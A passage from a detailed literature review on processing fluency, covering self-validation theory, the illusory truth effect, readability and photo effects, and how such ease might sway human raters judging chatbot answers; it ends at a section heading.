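Most of the evidence comes from a small network of researchers around the Autonomous University of Madrid, where Briñol works, and Ohio State University, where Petty works. One or both of them worked on the studies of nodding, power, credibility, mood, exam performance and athletes. Neither co-wrote the solar power study by Santos and colleagues, but its second author, Javier Horcajo, led the study of athletes, which Briñol and Petty both worked on.

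One web search, which wasn't exhaustive, found no preregistered replication of self-validation theory. Preregistration means researchers publicly commit to their hypothesis and analysis before they see the data, which makes it harder to keep trying analyses until one gives a positive result.

Samples have grown only modestly since 2002. Carroll, Briñol and colleagues (2020), in *Feeling prepared increases confidence in any accessible thoughts*, tested whether words related to being prepared would make people rely more on their thoughts about a rise in tuition fees. Their first study had 84 students. They had calculated that 79 would give them an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.64 standard deviations, the average from two earlier studies by members of the same network.

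Significant results from small studies tend to overestimate effects, so basing a new study's sample size on them can make that study too small as well. If the true effect were 0.4, a study with 84 people would detect it only about 44 per cent of the time. The study of 127 psychology students had a target of 186, but the researchers recruited whoever they could in a week, which left a 64 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected.

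Those odds make a long run of successes look suspicious. The studies of nodding, power, credibility, mood, preparedness and exam scores all reported the predicted pattern. If each had a 64 per cent chance of doing so, all six would succeed only about 7 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent each, that rises to about 26 per cent. These calculations are rough, because the published experiments aren't a random sample and some may have had better odds. Still, either the effects are fairly large or some unsuccessful studies were never published.

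Santos and colleagues had 134 students read arguments for solar power and list their thoughts. The students then learned that the message came from people who shared their taste in paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, or from people who preferred the other painter. Students' thoughts predicted their attitudes better when the source shared their taste. The researchers chose their sample size by assuming a medium-sized effect rather than relying on earlier results.

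Random assignment makes old opinions about solar power an unlikely explanation, but the students were mostly favourable to begin with. On the index from −1 to +1, their thoughts averaged .68, or about 84 per cent favourable excluding neutral ones. The study therefore provides little evidence about people with mostly unfavourable thoughts, who matter most for testing whether learning the source strengthens the effect of people's existing thoughts or simply moves attitudes in one direction. In the procedure Santos and colleagues describe, the students also went straight from learning the source to rating their attitudes, so the researchers inferred thought confidence from the pattern of results without measuring it.

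Researchers outside the network have adapted its methods. In *Attitude confidence and source credibility in information foraging with social tags* (2019), a procedure derived from the 2002 work changed people's confidence in their own arguments before they searched for health information. Confident people tended to choose and approve of blog posts that matched their existing beliefs, but only when evaluating content, not while navigating toward it. This supports the general idea but limits where it applies. The study also differs from the original experiments because it tested existing attitudes and the search for information rather than fresh thoughts about a message.

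The best argument for the theory is that methods with different side effects produced the same crossing pattern, both in 2002 and in later studies that used nodding and remembered power. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately used several methods to make people feel prepared, so that the side effects of any one method would be less likely to explain the results.

But having many ways to raise confidence makes failures easy to dismiss. If one doesn't work, a researcher can blame the method and try another without doubting the theory. The theory makes this easier because it allows the same influence to have different effects depending on thinking, timing and meaning. Doubt can even make people rely on their thoughts more. When Horcajo and his colleagues combined a reminder of past doubts with a discouraging score on an intelligence test, participants relied on their thoughts more than people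 who had only recalled doubts. The researchers proposed that threatening doubt makes people want to regain their confidence. That may be right, but the theory can then explain either result unless researchers specify beforehand when a doubt will count as threatening.

An independent team could reduce this uncertainty by repeating one of the original procedures exactly, such as having people nod while they listen to strong or weak arguments. The study would need about 200 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations. Showing that the interaction occurs only among people who think hard would take about 800.

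## Are statements judged truer when they are easier to process, and by how much?

Psychologists have studied processing ease much more widely than thought confidence. Since 1977, researchers in at least a dozen countries have tested whether people judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before, and most have found this pattern, called the illusory truth effect. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, but it also leaves a memory of what the statement said, so the effect may not come from ease alone. In a smaller group of experiments, researchers did not repeat statements and changed only how easy they were to read.

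### The standard experiment

Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino ran one of the first studies in 1977. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect, participants judged the validity of true and false statements, such as that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. Two and four weeks later, they judged more statements, some of them repeats. They rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

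Most later experiments have a single session with two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements, often while doing something unrelated such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a longer list that mixes the earlier statements with new ones. Experimenters choose obscure trivia so that few participants know the answers. They also usually vary which statements each person sees first, so that a statement repeated for one participant is new for another. Any average difference in truth ratings between repeated and new statements must then come from the repetition.

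### How large is the effect of repetition?

The first meta-analysis of the effect, by Alice Dechêne and three colleagues in 2010, combined 51 studies and found that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. The estimate was lower, at 0.39 standard deviations, when researchers compared ratings of the same statement before and after repetition.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the illusory truth effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

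The size of this effect in rating points depends on how much people's ratings differ. In *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020), 132 people rated trivia from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). The published standard errors imply that people's average ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so an effect of 0.37 would be about 0.3 points. Someone who gave new statements an average of 4.1 would give repeated ones 4.4, the same change as raising three in every ten ratings by one point. That is too little to make most people believe something they had thought absurd, but it can move a judgment near the middle of the scale from false to true.

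At least for news, whether a headline is true seems to affect accuracy ratings several times as much as whether readers have seen it before. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled studies with 194,438 participants and found that people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations. The repetition effect for news headlines in the 2026 meta-analysis was only 0.17. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different headlines and experiments.

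Ye and colleagues found that repetition had an effect of 0.46 on judged truth for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Repetition therefore seems to make people more inclined to call statements true, whether or not they are, and to leave their ability to tell true from false roughly unchanged.

### How reliable is the estimate?

The fall from about 0.5 in 2010 to 0.37 in 2026 doesn't mean that the effect has faded. In their *Supplementary Information*, Ye and colleagues give an average of 0.57 before they corrected for small-study effects, the tendency of small studies to report larger effects than big ones. The correction fits the equation

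g = β₀ + β₁ × SE²

where g is a study's reported effect and SE is its standard error, which is larger in small studies. The corrected estimate is β₀, the effect that the equation predicts for a study so large that its standard error is zero. If β₀ were 0.37 and β₁ were 2, for instance, a study with a standard error of 0.3 would report 0.55 on average.

The correction removed about a third of the effect. Ye and colleagues warn that the method is less accurate when true effects vary a lot between studies, as they do here. But some correction seems necessary, because an earlier review found that 96 per cent of studies on the effect reported significant results.

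That review was *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, by Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021). They had planned a meta-analysis but dropped it because too many papers left out the figures it required. Expressing a difference in standard deviations requires knowing the standard deviation, and 23 of the 51 studies in the 2010 analysis did not report one. For those studies, Dechêne and her colleagues used an average from the others. Henderson and colleagues objected that researchers who report their standard deviations may also measure more precisely, in which case their smaller standard deviations would make the effects in the other studies look too large. They concluded that nobody could carry out a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature.

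Ye and colleagues estimated a corrected effect even though 136 of their 366 effect sizes lacked a standard deviation and 282 lacked the correlation between people's ratings of repeated and new statements. They filled the gaps three times, with the smallest, the median and the largest values that other studies had reported. The corrected effect was between 0.35 and 0.44. This answers much of the objection as long as the missing values fall within the range of the reported ones. It supports the claim that the effect is positive and fairly small, but not an estimate precise to two decimal places.

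Collecting the original responses is a better remedy because it makes the guesswork unnecessary. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (2026) describes an open database of individual responses from 12,249 participants in 59 studies, about a third as many studies as the meta-analysis covered.

The effect also varies widely. The variances that Ye and colleagues report imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.45 across experimental conditions, which is larger than the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, about one condition in five would have an effect below zero. The factors that Ye and colleagues examined together accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation between studies. For example, the effect was slightly negative on average in the 40 of 366 cases where researchers had signalled during the exposure phase that the statements were false.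 It was only 0.10 in the 78 cases where participants had already judged the truth of the statements on first reading.

The effect may also depend on the delay between the two phases. Dechêne and her colleagues found little sign of this, and the 2026 analysis found no consistent pattern, but meta-analyses compare studies that also differ in many other ways. *Dispelling illusions of truth* (Henderson, 2021) varied the delay within one experiment and found that the effect shrank steadily from an immediate test to tests after a day, a week and a month. A rater who judges an answer straight after reading it is closest to the immediate test, where the effect was largest.

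### Statements that are easier to read

Raters usually see a chatbot's answer once, so most effects of polish have little in common with those of repetition. An answer that states its conclusion at the top and again in a closing summary may be an exception. Ye and colleagues found that repeating the gist of a statement in other words raised its judged truth at least as much as repeating it exactly, though only 16 effect sizes came from gist repetition. But people in those experiments encountered the statement on two separate occasions, so it is only an inference that repetition within one answer would have the same effect.

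Formatting is more like a change in readability. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" were true. Each student saw 32 statements, half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background in colours that were easy to read (blue and red) or harder to read (green, yellow and light blue). Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy ones significantly more often.

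None of the students had seen the statements before, so the result showed that ease of processing could affect judgments of truth without repetition. The effect was very small, about 0.13 standard deviations, which would be a tenth of a point on a six-point scale like the one above.

*Reversing the Truth Effect* (Unkelbach, 2007) manipulated ease directly and also found that people judged easier statements truer. Vogel and colleagues found a contrast effect in both of their experiments, in which people judged a statement truer when it was unexpectedly easy to read after several hard ones. Psychologists were still testing this effect in 2024, when *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* (Aktepe and Heck) described two online studies, one preregistered, that tried to replicate an earlier contrast result.

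If that idea is right, a polished answer would benefit when raters compare it side by side with a plain one. Ye and colleagues made a similar point about repetition in their 2026 meta-analysis, noting that earlier studies found a larger effect when people judged a mix of repeated and new statements than when they judged only repeated ones. They could not confirm this. Only five of their 366 effect sizes came from experiments that gave repeated and new statements to separate groups. These averaged 0.17, with an interval from −0.28 to 0.61.

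### Contrast against repetition

Vogel and colleagues compared contrast and repetition in the same people. In their first experiment, 264 online workers rated how interesting 28 trivia statements were. They then saw 56 statements, half of them new and half paraphrases of the earlier ones, so that the content of the paraphrases was familiar but the printed sentence was not. For example, "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag" came back with the same meaning but a different word order. Half of the new statements and half of the paraphrases had high contrast between text and background, and the rest had low contrast. One group of workers judged whether each statement was true, and the other judged how pretty it looked.

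The second experiment had 102 participants. They saw each statement for five seconds and learned only after it had disappeared whether they were to judge its truth or its looks, so they had to attend to both. These are the average truth ratings on the six-point scale:

| Statements | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| New content | 4.09 | 3.79 |
| Repeated content | 4.52 | 4.61 |
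| Low contrast | 4.26 | 4.08 |
| High contrast | 4.36 | 4.32 |

Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.43 points in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second. Contrast raised them by 0.10 and 0.24, about a quarter as much each time.

Vogel and colleagues' low-contrast statements were extremely faint, with contrast ratios below 1.5. The ratio runs from 1, where text and background are equally bright, to 21 for black on white, and accessibility guidelines set a minimum of 4.5 for ordinary text. Some participants may not have managed to read every low-contrast statement in five seconds, and people who can't read a statement will probably guess near the middle of the scale, at 3.5. Those guesses alone would lower the low-contrast ratings, since the averages were above 4, so part of the 0.24 may reflect illegible text. Plain and polished chatbot answers are both normally dark text on a light background,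 so they differ far less in legibility than the statements that produced these modest effects.

Vogel and colleagues concluded that people distinguish between how easy a statement is to see and how easy it is to understand, and rely more on whichever is relevant to the question. In the published *Peer Review File* for the 2026 meta-analysis, two reviewers questioned this kind of conclusion. They accepted that contrast has had a smaller effect than repetition, but argued that nobody can rank the two types of ease without first matching the manipulations, so that high contrast and repetition make a statement feel equally easy. Otherwise, contrast could have a smaller effect only because its manipulation was weaker.

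Ye and colleagues agreed and added a passage to their draft suggesting that repetition may simply produce a stronger feeling of ease. Another reviewer replied that no data directly supported this, and that some suggested a real difference between the two types.

In Vogel and colleagues' experiments, high contrast raised ratings of how pretty the statements looked by 1.0 point in the first and 1.3 in the second, while repetition had no reliable effect in the first and added only 0.16 in the second. This counts against the idea that contrast simply produces less ease than repetition, because it should then have had the smaller effect on both truth and beauty ratings. But legible colours may also look better for reasons unrelated to ease, so the reviewers' demand for matched manipulations still stands.

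Formatting probably falls somewhere between contrast and paraphrase. Vogel and colleagues chose those two because each affects mainly one type of ease, and they acknowledged that other ways of making text easier would affect both. A larger typeface mostly makes text easier to see. Headings and numbered steps also show how the parts of an answer fit together, which makes its meaning easier to grasp. If judgments of truth depend mainly on ease of understanding, good structure could affect raters more than the contrast experiments suggest, but none of these experiments tested this.

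### Easy names and concrete words

Ease can also come from something shown with the claim, such as the name of the person who sent it in. Newman, Sanson and colleagues (2014), in *People with Easier to Pronounce Names Promote Truthiness of Claims*, told 105 psychology students that international students had sent in their favourite trivia, some of it wrong. Each claim, such as "Turtles are deaf", appeared with a name that was easy to pronounce, like Andrian Babeshko, or hard, like Yevgeny Dherzhinsky. The researchers matched the names by region and checked that the easy and hard ones had similar numbers of syllables. Students judged 55 per cent of the claims true when the name was easy and 50 per cent when it was hard.

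Five percentage points is about 0.3 standard deviations, given how much the students differed, and is well above Reber and Schwarz's contrast effect. The easy names raised acceptance of true claims from 54 to 62 per cent and of false claims from 45 to 49 per cent. The two increases did not differ reliably, so the effect of easy names also looks like response bias.

Newman and colleagues also argued that easy names made claims more believable, rather than hard names making them less so, because 55 per cent was above a baseline of 52.34 per cent. That baseline is unsuitable because it is the share of correct answers people gave to these claims in earlier testing, whereas the experiment measured the share of claims that students called true. If half the claims are false, someone who calls them all true gets only half the answers right. The experiment therefore shows a difference between easy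 and hard names, but not whether easy names raised belief or hard names lowered it. It also used only 16 names, so a few odd ones could have strongly influenced the result.

Wording is closer to what makes a chatbot's answers polished. In 2010 Jochim Hansen and Michaela Wänke reported that statements seem truer in concrete language than in abstract language. In an invented example, "the cheetah outruns every other land animal" is more concrete than "the cheetah is the fastest land animal", though both make the same claim. Henderson and two colleagues, with Hansen's help, tried to replicate the finding in two preregistered experiments. Neither produced an effect larger than the smallest one they had decided in advance would matter.

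Wording could still have a tiny effect, but the concreteness effect is the only result in this group that other researchers are known to have retested under such strict conditions, and it did not hold up. In her thesis, which also covers the work on delay, Henderson considers the repetition effect robust but sees reason to be sceptical of other truth effects that depend on subtle manipulations. The contrast effect has better support than the concreteness effect did, because several teams have reported it. But the name study and the original contrast study date from before preregistration was common, and small effects from that period have often shrunk when retested.

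### From trivia to paragraphs

The repetition effect is well established for a narrow kind of material. Of the 181 studies Henderson and colleagues catalogued, 75 per cent used trivia. Most took place in a single session, and more than half recruited students. Only 6 per cent tested people more than a month after they first saw the statements. All the first authors worked in 12 Western countries, nearly half of them in the United States. The 2026 analysis added newer work, but only two of its 99 articles came from outside Europe, North America and Oceania. The methods varied widely, with 55 tasks for the exposure phase and 19 ways of measuring judged truth.

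Experimenters prefer trivia because few people know the answers, so ease of processing can affect the judgment more. Ye and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the effect was smaller for headlines, which researchers don't always choose to be ambiguous. Raters of AI answers vary widely in how much they know about the subject. One checking a recipe or a paragraph of familiar history can draw on what she knows, but one reading an unfamiliar legal argument may be in much the same position as a student judging whether Osorno is in Chile. She may be able to look the answer up, though, which participants in these experiments normally weren't meant to do.

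Raters also do a different task from participants in the trivia studies, who decided whether a single sentence was true. Raters often decide which of two answers is better, or how helpful an answer is, and truth is only part of that. They may also have to give one verdict on a paragraph containing a dozen claims and the reasons for them. If ease made each claim seem slightly truer, the effects might add up across the paragraph, disappear once the rater had reasons to weigh, or matter only when a single false claim decides whether the answer is any good. Experiments with isolated sentences can't distinguish between these possibilities.

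## Why does ease feel like truth, and when does the effect vanish or reverse?

Psychologists have proposed three main explanations for why statements that are easy to process seem truer. The explanations overlap, but each predicts the effect will disappear under different conditions.

The simplest explanation is misattribution. A reader finds a claim easy to read because it is printed in dark type, and she takes that ease as a sign that the claim is true. This explanation predicts that she will stop doing so once she realizes the ease comes from the type.

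But a reader could just as well take ease as a sign that a claim is trite. A second explanation is that people connect ease with truth because they have learned that true statements are usually easier to process. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) describe ease as a cue that people can sense directly and use to judge something they can't. Walkers use haze in a similar way to judge how far away a hill is. If people learned to connect ease with truth, new experience should be able to weaken or reverse that connection.

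The third explanation is that ease affects judgments of truth only when it differs from what people expect. If every statement is equally easy to process, people have no difference to notice, so the effect should vanish.

*Illusory implications* describes Daniel Gilbert's account, in which people at first believe any idea they think about and must later "unbelieve" it. Ease plays no part in this account. It could explain why people accept repeated statements, but not why pale type makes a new statement seem less true, since people think about the idea whether the type is pale or dark.

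### Is ease a reasonable sign of truth?

If people have learned to connect ease with truth, relying on ease may be sensible. Silva (2016) points out that a statement has one true version and many false ones. Suppose 60 of every 100 mentions of an invention give the right year, and the other 40 are spread evenly over eight wrong years. People then meet the right year 12 times as often as any one wrong year. The argument fails for popular myths, because most people who are wrong about those make the same mistake.

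Ease can be a useful cue to truth even if the link between them is loose. Suppose 60 per cent of the true statements a person meets feel easy, but only 40 per cent of the false ones do, and true and false statements are equally common. An easy statement has a 60 per cent chance of being true. The chance drops to 50 per cent if true and false statements feel equally easy, and to 40 per cent if the figures are swapped. A chatbot can give a wrong answer the same headings and smooth sentences as a right one, so polish may be of very little help to a rater judging whether an answer is right, even if it was a fair guide in most of what she has read before.

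All this assumes that true statements feel easier. Researchers tested this in five experiments with 712 participants. People judged true statements easier to read than false ones, and did so again in a larger preregistered replication. But the difference disappeared for statements whose truth they didn't know. People also found correct calculations easier to read and listen to than incorrect ones.

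How easy a sentence feels to read therefore seems to depend on what people believe, whether or not the belief is true. For a rater who knows the subject, ease may work as a quick summary of her knowledge. A rater who doesn't should find correct and incorrect answers equally easy to read, apart from differences in things like layout and wording, and she has the least other information to judge them by. Ease ratings may also exaggerate the link between belief and ease, because someone might call a sentence easy to read simply because she agrees with it.

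### Teaching people that ease means false

Christian Unkelbach tested the learning explanation by teaching people the opposite connection. In *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency* (2006), participants judged whether items were old (seen before) or new. People normally take ease as a sign that something is old. During training, the correct answer tended to be "old" for items that were hard to process and "new" for easy ones. Afterwards, participants were more likely to call the hard items old, whether the difficulty came from colour contrast or from having to rotate the items mentally.

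He then applied the method to truth in *Reversing the Truth Effect*. Participants trained on simple statements such as "The formula for water is H2O". One group saw true statements in high contrast and false ones in low contrast, and another saw the opposite. For a control group, contrast was unrelated to truth. When participants later judged new statements, those who had learned to link legible text with falsehood rated the more legible statements as less true.

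People might have learned only a rule about colours, such as "pale means true", without changing how they interpreted ease. To test this, Unkelbach ran a third experiment that trained people with colour contrast and then tested them with repeated statements, and the reversal carried over. But in two later experiments by other researchers, a reversal learned through contrast did not carry over to repetition, and people found it harder to learn a reversal through repetition. Training clearly changes how people use the kind of ease they trained on, but it is less certain whether it changes how they interpret ease in general.

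In *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, Unkelbach and Stahl separated the feeling of ease from how people use it. They concluded that repetition automatically makes processing easier, but that people's interpretation of the ease isn't automatic and can change.

*When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) tested whether people can learn to ignore ease. Across five experiments, people relied on ease more when doing so had previously given them correct answers. In the first experiment, 88 students judged 56 obscure statements, all true, in colours that were easy or hard to read. The feedback was rigged so that one group was always told the legible statements were true, while for the other group legibility was unrelated to the feedback. The statements were obscure because people who already know the answers may seem to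 rely on ease when they are really using their knowledge.

A rater could therefore learn to ignore polish if she finds out which polished answers were wrong, but without that feedback she has little reason to change her habits.

### Easier than what?

Jochim Hansen, Alice Dechêne and Michaela Wänke reported in 2008 that high-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the statements just before had a different contrast. The following year, they and a colleague found that repetition also had no effect when participants saw only statements they had seen before. They reason that people notice a change more readily than a steady state, and that a change is more likely to mean something.

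Expectations may affect whether people use the feeling of ease or difficulty without changing how strong it is. In another experiment, Hansen and Wänke led participants to expect an easy or a difficult task, then asked them for either two or eight arguments about voting over the internet. Participants found two arguments equally easy to produce whatever they expected, but their attitudes reflected the ease or difficulty only when it surprised them.

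Newman, Garry and colleagues (2015), in *Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts*, asked people to judge claims such as "Macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches". The claims appeared with a related photo (such as macadamia nuts), an unrelated photo (such as a trash can) or no photo. None of the photos showed whether a claim was true.

The table shows how far each type of photo shifted response bias toward "true", compared with claims that had no photo. The shifts are in the units of signal detection theory, a standard way of separating response bias from discernment. A shift of 0.16 would raise the share of claims someone calls true from 50 per cent to about 56 per cent. The brackets contain 95 per cent confidence intervals.

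| What each person saw | Related photos | Unrelated photos |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photo | +0.16 (0.09 to 0.23) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.08) |
| Claims with one type of photo and claims with none | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.03) |
| Only one type of claim | −0.02 (−0.11 to 0.07) | −0.06 (−0.14 to 0.02) |

Related photos made claims seem truer only if the same person also judged claims without photos. The last row is unlikely to be a failure to detect a real effect, because the estimates for related photos in the last two rows differ by 0.19, about three times the standard error of the difference. The last row also includes more people than the row above, 602 compared with 381.

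It is less clear that expectation is the reason. Newman and colleagues suggest that mixing claims with and without photos may draw attention to the photos because they change from one claim to the next. People who see a photo every time may turn to something else that varies, such as whether they recognise a name. They might also ignore the photos altogether, but Newman and colleagues doubt this. In a similar experiment where each person saw claims either all with photos or all without, people took slightly longer over claims with photos throughout, as they would if they kept looking at them.

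A photo might also work as flimsy evidence. One participant who was thinking aloud accepted the macadamia claim because the nuts "kind of look like peaches". Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, compared the two possibilities using comparative claims, and an earlier conference abstract, *When Photos Backfire* (2018), gives the main result. To use an invented example, if the claim were that pears contain more fibre than apples, a photo of pears, the subject, would raise acceptance and a photo of apples would lower it. If people simply treated any related photo as support, both photos should raise acceptance. The result makes more sense if people start by thinking about the pears and a picture of apples gets in the way.

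Researchers have since confirmed the basic photo effect in six preregistered experiments, though photos made some claims seem less true. The researchers also found some sign that photos had more influence on quick decisions.

These results suggest that having raters score answers one at a time wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage a polished answer may have in a side-by-side comparison, because participants in the photo experiments also judged claims one at a time. A rater whose queue mixes polished and plain answers is in much the same position as someone who sees some claims with photos and some without. The closest match to the bottom row of the table is a rater who sees answers that are all equally polished.

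Even a rater who sees only one answer has expectations. If she is used to neat chatbot answers, neatness may not raise an answer's score, but untidiness may lower it. These are inferences from trivia experiments.

### When people notice the cause

Scholl and colleagues describe a 1991 experiment by Norbert Schwarz and others in which people judged their own assertiveness. People normally base such judgments partly on how easily examples come to mind, but they stopped doing so when they could attribute the ease or difficulty to something unrelated. Psychologists call this discounting.

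People sometimes discount ease without being prompted, and may discount it too much. Daniel Oppenheimer found in 2004 that people overcorrected when estimating how common something was if they could see another reason why it came easily to mind. For example, someone might realise that a surname comes to mind only because a president had it, and then guess that it is rarer than it is. Similarly, a rater warned about formatting might mark down a good answer for being neat.

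The photos affected people's judgments even though they were in plain view. Participants believed the study was about visual and verbal learning, so they probably didn't suspect that a picture of nuts was making a claim seem truer. If they had, Newman and colleagues would have expected them to answer "false" more often when a related photo appeared. A rater can likewise see headings and bullet points without realising they affect her opinion of the content. Side-by-side comparison makes a difference in polish more noticeable, which should increase its influence, but it could also make it easier for the rater to recognise that influence and correct for it.

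People may also rely less on ease when they have better information. In the first experiment of *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, participants saw whether each statement came from an expert, a layperson or an unknown source. The source affected their truth judgments, but pictures did not. The researchers could only speculate about why.

Encouraging people to be careful has had mixed results. Bell (2025) found no illusory truth effect when instructions focused people on accuracy. But in *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a thesis with 668 participants, a cue meant to motivate people didn't stop repetition from raising their belief in claims that most people know are false.

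### When people know the answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found that repetition made statements seem truer even to participants who showed on a later test that they knew better. Fazio called this knowledge neglect, the failure to use what one knows. For decades, researchers had assumed that people rely on ease only when they don't know whether a statement is true.

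They also compared two models of how people answer. In one, people search their memory first and use ease only if the search fails. In the other, ease can settle the matter before any search. Let K be the chance that a person retrieves the right answer, F the chance that ease leads her to say "true", and G the chance that she says "true" when guessing. Her chance of calling a false statement true is then

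- with knowledge first: (1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]
- with ease first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

The table shows the percentage of "true" answers each model predicts before and after repetition, if G is 0.5 and repetition raises F from 0 to 0.1. K is 0 for unknown statements and 0.9 for known ones. The figures are invented.

| Model | Unknown statement | Known truth | Known falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
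| Knowledge first | 50 → 55 | 95 → 95.5 | 5 → 5.5 |
| Ease first | 50 → 55 | 95 → 95.5 | 5 → 14.5 |

The models make different predictions only for falsehoods that people clearly recognise as false. If knowledge comes first, repetition barely changes an informed person's ability to tell true from false. If ease comes first, repetition shrinks the gap between her acceptance of known truths and known falsehoods from 90 points to 81. If polish works the same way, the knowledge-first model implies that it mainly sways raters who don't know the subject, while the ease-first model implies that it also makes experts less accurate.

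Fazio and her colleagues found that the ease-first model fitted their data better, but *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (December 2025) disputes this. In the original knowledge-first model, F and G affect the predictions only through the combination F + (1 − F) × G. Many pairs of values give the same result, so the data can't determine either one. The 2025 paper fixes this problem. It also allows for people retrieving knowledge less often when a statement is false, because recognising that a sentence conflicts with what one remembers takes an extra step. When both models were then applied to seven existing data sets, neither fitted clearly better.

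The challengers next ran an experiment with 198 online participants that included wildly implausible falsehoods, for which the two models' predictions differ most. Repetition raised "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results well, and the ease-first model fitted them badly.

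Their second experiment supports the knowledge-first model less clearly. It gave 126 students either a helpful or an irrelevant hint before each statement. For the false statement that a helicopter is an airplane without an engine, the helpful hint was that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not. The knowledge-first model again fitted better than its rival, but a standard test rejected it too (p = .001). If knowledge comes first, the helpful hints should also have shrunk the effect of repetition. They made people far more accurate, but the effect didn't shrink. Together, the two experiments suggest that firm knowledge reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, since it was still 0.17 for implausible falsehoods.

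In the preprint *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, another research team ran three experiments that varied the share of true statements. Varying that share changes how readily people say "true", which helps to separate this readiness from their ability to tell true from false. The results favoured the idea that repetition weakens that ability. But if people know more about true statements than false ones, as the December 2025 challengers also assumed, the researchers couldn't rule out that repetition only makes people readier to say "true".

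Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, analyzed both people's answers and how long they took to decide. They used a diffusion model, which assumes that a person gathers evidence over time until she has enough to answer "true" or "false". The model separately estimates how fast the evidence builds up, how close to "true" she starts, and how long she spends on other things, such as reading.

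In the first experiment, 75 people judged statements they had seen ten minutes or a week earlier, along with new ones. Repetition sped up the build-up of evidence, shortened the time spent on everything other than weighing evidence, and moved the starting point toward "true". All three effects were weaker after a week. In the second experiment, 81 people reread a question and then judged a one-word answer to it. Repetition no longer sped up the build-up of evidence once they saw the answer, but it still moved the starting point toward "true". When the analysis included the time spent reading the question, the faster build-up returned, which suggests that people start weighing the evidence while still reading.

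Polish is more likely to affect the starting point than the evidence, because good formatting doesn't give a rater any memory of the claims. A starting point closer to "true" matters most when the evidence is weak. In a standard version of the model, a shift that raises the chance of answering "true" from 50 to 55 per cent when there is no evidence either way raises it only from about 2 to 3 per cent when the evidence against the claim is strong.

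## Is easy-to-read text better liked and less closely examined?

Raters of AI answers judge more than whether an answer is true, so polish could raise a score by making the answer pleasant to read. Polish could also lead raters to check the answer less carefully. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a person may enjoy a well-printed contract and still read every clause.

### Liking what is easy to see

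Most of the early evidence on liking comes from pictures. *Effects of perceptual fluency on affective judgments* (Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz, 1998) reports three experiments with 109 people in total. In the first, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by a rough outline that flashed up too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognised the object faster and rated it prettier. In the other two experiments, people preferred images that had higher contrast or stayed on the screen longer.

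People also rated the high-contrast images as less ugly. Some psychologists think ease affects liking because it is a neutral feeling that people attribute to whatever quality they are judging. On that view, people asked to rate ugliness should have found the high-contrast images uglier, because they were easier to see. But critics pointed out that the result may not rule this view out. People might find it unnatural to rate ugliness, and instead rate prettiness and reverse the answer.

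Winkielman and Cacioppo (2001), in *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, avoided this problem by recording electrical activity over the muscles that produce smiles and frowns, which can reveal reactions too faint to see. In their first study, 16 students looked at drawings that followed matching or mismatching outlines. Half the students rated how positive their reactions were, and the other half rated how negative they were. Among those rating positive reactions, matching outlines produced more activity in the smiling muscle and raised the average rating from 2.19 to 2.46 on a four-point scale. In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for between 0.3 and 0.9 seconds. Students liked the drawings more when they saw them for longer, and their smiling muscles responded more. Ease of processing did not affect the frowning muscle in either study.

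These studies are very small. In the first, with eight people in the group, the difference in ratings is significant only on a one-sided test. The students who rated their negative reactions also showed no extra smiling, though they should have if ease produces pleasure automatically. The second study partly answers this objection, because everyone was asked to attend to both kinds of reaction and the effect still appeared.

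The pleasure may not last. The smiling muscle responded only in the first two seconds after a picture disappeared. In a separate experiment, high contrast made images look prettier when people saw them for up to three seconds, but not when they saw them for ten. Raters usually spend much longer than ten seconds on an answer.

*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, a review by Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), describes an experiment on whether people's judgments rely on ease itself or on the pleasant feeling it produces. Participants liked pictures more when a related word came first. This preference remained among participants told that the background music might affect how easily things came to mind, but disappeared among those told that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. So warning raters that formatting makes an answer easier to read may not be enough. Warning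 them that it makes the answer feel more pleasant might work better, though participants in this experiment judged pictures, not text.

### Fonts, handwriting and long words

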